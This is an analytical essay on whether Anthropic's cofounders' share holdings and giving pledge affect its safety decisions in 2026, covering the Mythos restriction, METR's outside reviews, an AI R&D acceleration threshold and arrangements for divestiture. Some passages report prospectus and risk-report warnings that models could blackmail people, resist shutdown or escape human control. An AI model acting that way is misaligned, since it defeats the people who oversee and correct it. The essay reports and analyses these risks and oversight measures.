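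In June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The company expected many other AI developers to have similar models within six to 12 months and warned that some might release them without comparable safeguards.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up. It also offered participants up to $100 million in free use, a modest sum for a company that took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter. The program brought the model to some of the world's largest technology companies and banks, and it drew enormous publicity to how capable Anthropic's models had become. Within two months the company's valuation had more than doubled.

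A shortage of computing power may also have made a wide release difficult. Mythos cost several times as much to use as Anthropic's best public model. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company was so short of computing power in the third quarter that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. That quarter came after the restriction, and the company gave a safety reason for restricting Mythos, so the shortage is only a possible part of the explanation.

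Limiting sales also left Anthropic free to use the model itself. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. On that view, a restricted release guards against hackers but does little about the risk that AI could escape human control. Someone who emphasizes rivalry would have predicted that Anthropic would give up some sales but keep a powerful research tool.

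Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos widely still fits the first position reasonably well, since wider sales would probably have brought in more revenue that spring. But leaders without such a pledge can make the same choice. A week later, OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted users.

### A slowdown that depends on everyone

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier." His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Jack Clark had earlier put the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60%. Amodei called on the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic said it would join a slowdown if its rivals verifiably did.

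Anthropic adopted one part of the proposal on its own, committing to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators are supposed to check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

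The bank comparison is weak because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But an evaluator with access to internal data can be useful even without authority, because it can publish an unwelcome conclusion, as METR did weeks later.

Letting evaluators in cost Anthropic little money, though it created a real risk of bad publicity shortly before the listing. A slowdown would have cost far more, and the company offered it only conditionally. If the pledge had made the cofounders indifferent to the share price, they might have briefly slowed down alone to show it was possible. They did not, but even a cofounder with no financial interest could sincerely believe that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. The proposal is therefore better evidence of how the cofounders see their competitors than of the pledge's effect on their decisions.

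### METR's reviews before the listing

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic was then expected to revise the public version.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," though it added that the evidence could still support "very low." The admission was mildly costly for a company preparing to sell shares.

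On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. The review was fairly light because the reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

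METR studied research speed in much more depth. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

The staff measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a doubling is far from certain. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

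The public learned these conclusions on November 5, less than two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

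That reason fits a safety motive and a competitive motive equally well. If fast AI progress is dangerous, so is helping competitors go faster, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead and therefore its share price. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions, which makes the redactions less revealing than if they had hidden those conclusions.

METR also found that the August report had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report.

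The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a safety threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

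If valuation still influences the cofounders, we would expect errors like this one, where a close call gets the more convenient public wording. It could also be ordinary caution about an uncertain number, and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public knows about the gap only because Anthropic let METR read the private report, which a company determined to hide the acceleration would not have done three months before a listing.

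### The November 10 filing

Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in the two weeks after it first filed the S-1. In the October 26 version, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had made "a determination that we have met this threshold," based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

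Zinner sets out three conditions for meeting the threshold. AI must produce as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy counts acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it observes, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met even though it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it.

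Declaring it early was arguably the careful choice, because benchmark scores show how good the research was months ago, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Anthropic made the statement, one of its most important on safety that year, in an amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

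METR may have influenced the timing of the November 2 amendment. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment before publication, so it had probably seen the conclusions when it filed the amendment, three days before METR published them. Securities law also gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose a threshold that METR had just suggested it might already have crossed. Even managers who cared only about money would have wanted to disclose it.

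The statement may not have cost Anthropic anything. The company's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, so an investor could read the statement as a safety warning or as proof that the plan was working. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 825 million shares. The next day the company sold 980 million, at a price above its original range. Strong demand had many causes, but the threshold plainly did not deter buyers.

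Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems. The company also plans new security research and more thorough tests of whether its models are aligned. These measures could be expensive, but they do not delay any model. Anthropic's leaders would have faced a harder choice if the 2023 commitment to pause had still applied. The company would have had to show that its safeguards were ready or halt training a week before the largest share sale in history.

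Mowshowitz drew a much more alarming conclusion from METR's findings than the one in the filing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calculates that extending the trend would put fully automated AI research less than a year away, and he points out that the companies could choose to stop. He also allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Anthropic had not announced a slowdown by early December.

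### How the S-1 describes catastrophe

Before Anthropic filed, journalists wondered how its lawyers would handle the risk of catastrophe from AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives," and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor in which the company could not guarantee that its products would not cause civilization to collapse.

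The real filing is less dramatic but still unusual. According to a summary from *The Register* quoted by Tsai, Anthropic warns that its models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks" to society. The company also warns that, as AI does more of its research, the company may lose sight of some processes, which could become difficult for any group of people "to understand and control."

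Mowshowitz thought this understated the danger. He noted that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats keeping AI aligned as an ordinary technical problem.

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic tells buyers about its duties as a public benefit corporation, so investors who dislike those duties were warned before they bought. It says it wants to help bring humanity safely into an era in which AI has tremendous influence.

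Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had left itself wide discretion to decide whether it was benefiting society. The article compares the promise with Google's "Don't Be Evil," which was prominent in Google's 2004 prospectus but never legally binding. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

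The S-1 is poor evidence about the cofounders' motives either way, because Anthropic's lawyers had to consider lawsuits and regulators. A wish for a high share price may have shaped its tone, but Anthropic still told investors that its product might one day escape human control.

### Why these cases settle little

A reputation for safety can be worth a lot of money. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September 2026. Businesses that depend so heavily on a supplier have good reason to prefer one that seems careful. That reputation may also help a company gain regulators' trust and hire people who worry about AI. The Pentagon refusal and the limits on Mythos both strengthened Anthropic's reputation for safety, so a cofounder who cared only about the share price might have made the same choices.

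The pledge's effect is hard to isolate because all of the 2026 decisions came after it. The cofounders mentioned it publicly in December 2024 and may have agreed on it earlier. One decision from before the announcement suggests they were already willing to forgo revenue. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. Holding Claude back may have cost Anthropic billions in the long run, but its shares were worth little then, so the decision put far less of the cofounders' own wealth at risk than a similar one would today.

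Nobody can observe what the seven cofounders would have done in 2026 without the pledge. Comparing them with leaders of other companies helps only slightly, because those leaders differ from them in many ways, including their beliefs about AI, their investors and their need for government contracts. Anthropic's decisions are also mixed, and each of the three positions has some support among them. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that sometimes takes bold stands at substantial cost and at other times does things he finds deeply disappointing.

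The costs in these cases were also small compared with the cost of halting a leading model. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a pause had cut a year's revenue by that amount, and investors had still valued the company at roughly 40 times its annual revenue, as they did in late November, its value would have fallen by about $216 billion, or 14% of the listing valuation. Each cofounder would have lost about $2.8 billion on paper. At the same multiple, losing the entire Pentagon contract, counted as one year's revenue, would have lowered the company's value by $8 billion and each cofounder's stake by about $100 million.

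A long pause could cost much more, because investors would probably also expect less future growth. In 2026 Anthropic refused a customer, restricted a product and let in outside evaluators, but it did not stop developing a leading model while its rivals carried on.

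## Arrangements that would cut the tie between share price and safety decisions

Anthropic's record in 2026 is not enough to determine how much the share price still influences the cofounders, but they could limit its effect on safety decisions. They could irrevocably give away the shares they have pledged, sell enough shares that a fall in the price would cost them little, or leave the riskiest decisions to people who own no Anthropic stock.

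The table applies each arrangement to one cofounder's remaining 237 million shares. It uses the same scenario as before, in which delaying a model cuts the $83 share price by 10%.

| Arrangement | Private loss | Loss to the cofounder's gifts | Does the lockup allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $1.97 billion | None | Yes |
| The pledge as it stands | $0.39 billion | $1.57 billion | Yes |
| 80% in a foundation or donor-advised fund | $0.39 billion | $1.57 billion | Perhaps |
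| The same, once the charity has sold the shares | $0.39 billion | None | Partly, from May 2027 |
| A promise to keep only $4 billion | None | $1.97 billion | Yes, but most gifts must wait |
| The pledge, plus selling the kept fifth over five years (after one year) | $0.31 billion | $1.57 billion | From May 2027 |
| 80% given and sold, and another 18% sold | $0.04 billion | None | Fully by November 2027 |
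| The pledge, with people who own no shares deciding on releases | $0.39 billion | $1.57 billion | Yes |

### Giving the shares away now

An irrevocable gift of the promised 80% would leave a sincere cofounder's financial interests unchanged, but it would give one who might back out less to lose from a fall in the share price. A cofounder who thinks there is a 50% chance of keeping everything would personally lose $1.18 billion, on average, if the price fell by 10%. After the gift, the loss would be $0.39 billion.

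A contract with a named charity could achieve much the same, since the charity could sue a cofounder who backed out. Some people in effective altruism have suggested pressing the cofounders to make their pledges legally binding. But a cofounder would still own and vote the shares until donating them, and a contract with a distant deadline would have little effect on safety decisions in 2027.

Private foundations and donor-advised funds, the two usual recipients, differ mainly in how much control the donor keeps. A donor can run a private foundation and choose its board. The organization that owns a donor-advised fund's assets usually follows the donor's recommendations but doesn't have to. Tax law limits how much of a company a private foundation can own, but it generally exempts holdings of up to 2%. One cofounder's promised shares are about 1.4% of the 13.4 billion shares that MarketWatch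 counts as outstanding, so the law probably wouldn't force a foundation to sell them.

Moving shares to a donor-advised fund is therefore not enough to cut the tie. Until the fund sells them, a higher price means more money for causes the donor cares about. Dario Amodei's 4.6 million donated shares are a small example. A 10% fall from $83 would cost his chosen charities about $38 million.

Amodei also still votes those shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists two irrevocable proxies among the documents filed with the S-1. The proxies give the chief executive the votes of charitable shareholders, which suggests the charities cannot take the votes back at will.

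These votes hardly matter today, because 4.6 million of the 7.73 billion Class A shares carry about 0.03% of the general vote. If all seven cofounders gave away 80% on similar terms, they would keep nearly 9% of the general vote through shares they no longer owned, or about 17% if the Founder LLC's special share disappeared. A donor whose proxy ended when the charity sold the shares would also have a reason to discourage the sale.

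The cofounders could easily avoid this in future gifts by leaving the votes with the charity or requiring it to vote in the same proportions as other shareholders. They would lose almost no control, because the Founder LLC already gives them a majority.

### Selling the donated shares

If the charity sells the donated shares and buys a broad mix of investments, Anthropic's share price no longer affects the size of that gift. A private foundation would owe a 1.39% federal tax on its investment gains, or about $220 million on one cofounder's promised shares. A donor-advised fund normally would not owe this tax.

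The charity would give up any later rise in the share price. If it had sold 190 million shares at the November low of $73.85, it would have missed $8.7 billion of gains by the early December close. The sale would also have protected its future grants against a fall of the same size, which matters to charities that remember FTX's collapse.

If one cofounder sold their shares, most of the expected giving would still be tied to the share price, because their colleagues' gifts would depend on it. If all seven sold, about 45% of the expected giving that depends on the share price would no longer do so. The rest would come from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, its employees and the company's match.

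Selling the cofounders' 1.33 billion promised shares could push the price down, but the market could probably absorb them if charities sold them evenly over five years. That would be about a million shares a day. Investors traded 857 million on the first day, though ordinary days will be much quieter. MarketWatch warns that about 15.5 billion shares will gradually come out of lockups and could weigh on the price for a year or more. The promised shares are less than a tenth of that number.

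A bigger danger is that investors would read the sales as a sign that the cofounders had lost confidence in Anthropic. The cofounders could reduce that danger by telling the charity to sell a fixed number of shares each month and announcing the schedule in advance. Nobody at Anthropic could then time the sales around bad news, as some executives seem to have done with their gifts.

The lockup prevents most sales of the founders' shares for now. Novaknown reports that the founders can sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the debut. For one cofounder, that is about 69 million shares, or 36% of the shares the cofounder pledged to give away. If the cofounder gave all 69 million to a charity that sold them, the cofounder would still hold 168 million.

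### Shrinking the part a cofounder keeps

After giving away and diversifying 80%, a cofounder would still own $3.9 billion of Anthropic stock. If the cofounder promised to keep only $4 billion, a fall in the share price would reduce the gifts rather than the cofounder's own wealth, but that promise would depend on trust as much as the present pledge does.

The cofounder could guarantee the fixed sum by selling enough shares to put $4 billion in government bonds. At the top Californian tax rates, that would mean selling about $6.4 billion of stock, leaving $13.3 billion for charity instead of $15.7 billion. The cofounder would pay less tax by accepting a smaller private sum. Selling 18% of the stake would bring in about $2.2 billion after $1.3 billion of tax.

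A cofounder who sold the shares later would owe that tax anyway, so selling early costs a lot only if the shares would otherwise have gone to charity, or to heirs after the cofounder's death, when the tax on the gain disappears.

The final 2%, worth about $390 million, is harder to give up because a cofounder who sold it would lose their place in the Founder LLC. Anthropic created that rule, so it could presumably change the rule.

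New stock pay could also tie the cofounders' wealth to the share price again. Anthropic apparently granted each cofounder stock units in 2026. A cofounder who had sold all their other shares would still lose about $24 million on those units if the share price fell 10%. The company could solve this by paying the cofounders in cash from now on.

### Selling on a preset schedule

Executives of American companies often sell shares under Rule 10b5-1, a securities regulation that gives them a defense against charges of insider trading. The executive sets the number of shares, prices and dates for future sales, or gives a broker a formula for them, while having no important information that the public lacks. The broker then sells as planned, even if the executive has since learned something important.

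Since 2023, directors and executive officers have had to wait 90 to 120 days after adopting a plan before their first sale. Most other insiders wait 30 days. If Dario or Daniela Amodei adopted a plan by mid-January 2027, sales could begin when the first part of the lockup ends. But the cofounders often know about unreleased models and safety tests, so they may have difficulty finding a time when they can properly adopt a plan.

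A selling plan limits a cofounder's choice of when to sell, but it removes their financial interest in the share price only as they sell. A cofounder who sold the fifth of their stake they had not pledged to give away in equal parts over five years would sell about 2.4 million shares a quarter. After a year, a 10% fall in the share price would still cost them $315 million.

A plan to sell only above $120 a share would give a cofounder a strong reason to want the price above that level. Selling the same number of shares every quarter at the market price would avoid this, though the cofounder would still gain from a high price on each sale date.

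Executives have also profited from these plans. Alan Jagolinzer, an accounting researcher, found in a 2009 paper that sales under them tended to come before poor company performance. Regulators have since added the waiting periods and restricted overlapping plans. Executives can still cancel a plan, but doing so can weaken their legal defense, and companies must disclose cancellations by directors and executive officers.

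A preset plan is most useful for carrying out a decision to sell. If the cofounders adopted plans in early 2027 to sell most of the shares they don't intend to give away, outsiders could check whether they followed through.

### The rule for federal officials

The US government is stricter with its own officials. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), it is a crime for an executive branch employee to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own financial interests.

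The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, counts giving advice or a recommendation as participation. It also treats some others' interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, and any organization the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, with no exception for charities.

The law does not apply to private companies, but it provides a useful standard. If Anthropic adopted the same rule, a cofounder who had given away 80% would still have to stay out of any decision to release a model, because the remaining 20% would be worth $3.9 billion. Federal regulations generally let an official take part in a matter that involves specific companies while owning up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in them. The cofounder's remaining 20% would be more than 260,000 times that limit.

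Moving the other 80% to a foundation would not help if the cofounder served on its board, since the foundation would still own the stock. A donor-advised fund would probably pass the test because the donor is not an officer or trustee of the organization that owns the shares, even though the donor may care just as much about either gift. Selling the donated shares would solve the problem in both cases.

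The rule on spouses supports Holden Karnofsky's view of his own position. If he became a federal official, Daniela Amodei's shares would count as his financial interest, and he would have to stay out of matters that affected their value.

The federal rule does not cover the president, partly because nobody else can take over the president's constitutional duties. A similar exception would be harder to justify for Anthropic's chief executive. Even if someone argued that a chief executive cannot stay out of decisions about the company's main product, the board could assign a release decision to others.

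### Certificates of divestiture

The government also makes it cheaper for officials to sell. An official who must sell shares to comply with ethics rules can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before the sale. If they then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days, they owe no federal tax on the gain until they sell those investments. When Henry Paulson left Goldman Sachs to become Treasury secretary in 2006, he sold nearly $500 million of its stock under this system.

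Anthropic's cofounders don't qualify for this tax deferral. If they did, a cofounder who sold 18% of their stake, or about $3.5 billion of stock, could postpone roughly $840 million of federal tax. All seven together could postpone almost $6 billion.

Congress would have to change the law to offer this tax break to AI executives, and giving it to seven billionaires would be unpopular. If they held their new investments until death, the government would permanently lose much of the tax revenue. Lawmakers could limit the break to people who make safety decisions and have already given away most of their shares.

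### Letting people without shares decide

Anthropic could instead leave the cofounders' fortunes alone and remove their final say by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust or an outside auditor to approve any model that might cause catastrophic harm. The lockup doesn't prevent this, so Anthropic could adopt the rule before the cofounders are free to sell.

Choosing decision makers with no stake in the share price is difficult because, although the trustees hold no equity, the directors they elect can own stock. Chris Liddell, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, bought 60,240 shares at the listing price, according to Novaknown. A 10% fall would lose him about $500,000. A cofounder would lose far more, but Liddell's holding would still disqualify him under a rule that required decision makers to own no shares.

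The trust's approval would also need protection from the founders and employees, who Mowshowitz says can together overrule the trust. The cofounders might reasonably refuse to give up that power over every product, but they would give up less under a rule that covered only the most dangerous models.

Outside auditors can depend on a client financially without owning its stock. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in fees from Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that concealed the company's condition. A firm that audits AI companies could face similar pressure if it hoped to be rehired. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by having the trust choose the auditor, or by committing in advance to pay for several years of audits.

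Even independent reviewers would rely on cofounders such as Kaplan and Olah, who know the technology far better. Federal officials with a conflict of interest are barred from advising on the matter, but an equally strict rule at Anthropic could deprive reviewers of information they need. A more practical rule would let cofounders submit written evidence and answer questions but not vote.

Reviewers without shares can also be biased toward delay. They might take much of the blame if a model they approved caused harm, but get little credit for the benefits of releasing it. Anyone who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier would see unnecessary delays as a serious problem. But the reviewers' bias would run opposite to the cofounders' financial interest, which generally favors release.

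### What the cofounders would give up

Investors may object that founders build better companies when they own a lot of stock. Owners suffer if they waste money or if an accident destroys the business. A cofounder with a vote in the Founder LLC but few shares could take large risks mostly at other people's expense.

That is a reason to keep some stock, but it doesn't justify keeping $20 billion. The 2% that the Founder LLC requires is worth more than the stakes most chief executives of large American companies hold in their employers. Salaries, reputations and rivalry with other AI companies would also still motivate the cofounders. If those motives are as strong as many people think, selling shares would do the business little harm, though it would also do less for safety.

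The cofounders may also want to choose causes later. Pollard reports that questions persist about the charitable priorities of Anthropic's new donors. A cofounder can put shares in a donor-advised fund today and choose the charities in ten years. Many people consider that freedom a flaw of such funds, but here it removes a reason to delay the gift.

Cofounders would lose some flexibility, because charitable money cannot pay for election campaigns and grants to ordinary businesses face tight restrictions. A cofounder who wanted to fund either could use the fifth of their wealth they had not pledged, which is worth more than most foundations' assets.

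Selling the shares would also make a cofounder's warnings less striking, because the cofounder would no longer lose money by giving them. But owning the shares makes a cofounder's reassurances less believable, because the cofounder gains financially if the public accepts them. An AI company tells the public that a model is safe enough every time it releases one, and its leaders rarely announce that a model is too dangerous to sell. So the cofounders would probably gain more credibility than they lost by selling, and an irrevocable gift of $16 billion would be hard to dismiss as an empty gesture.
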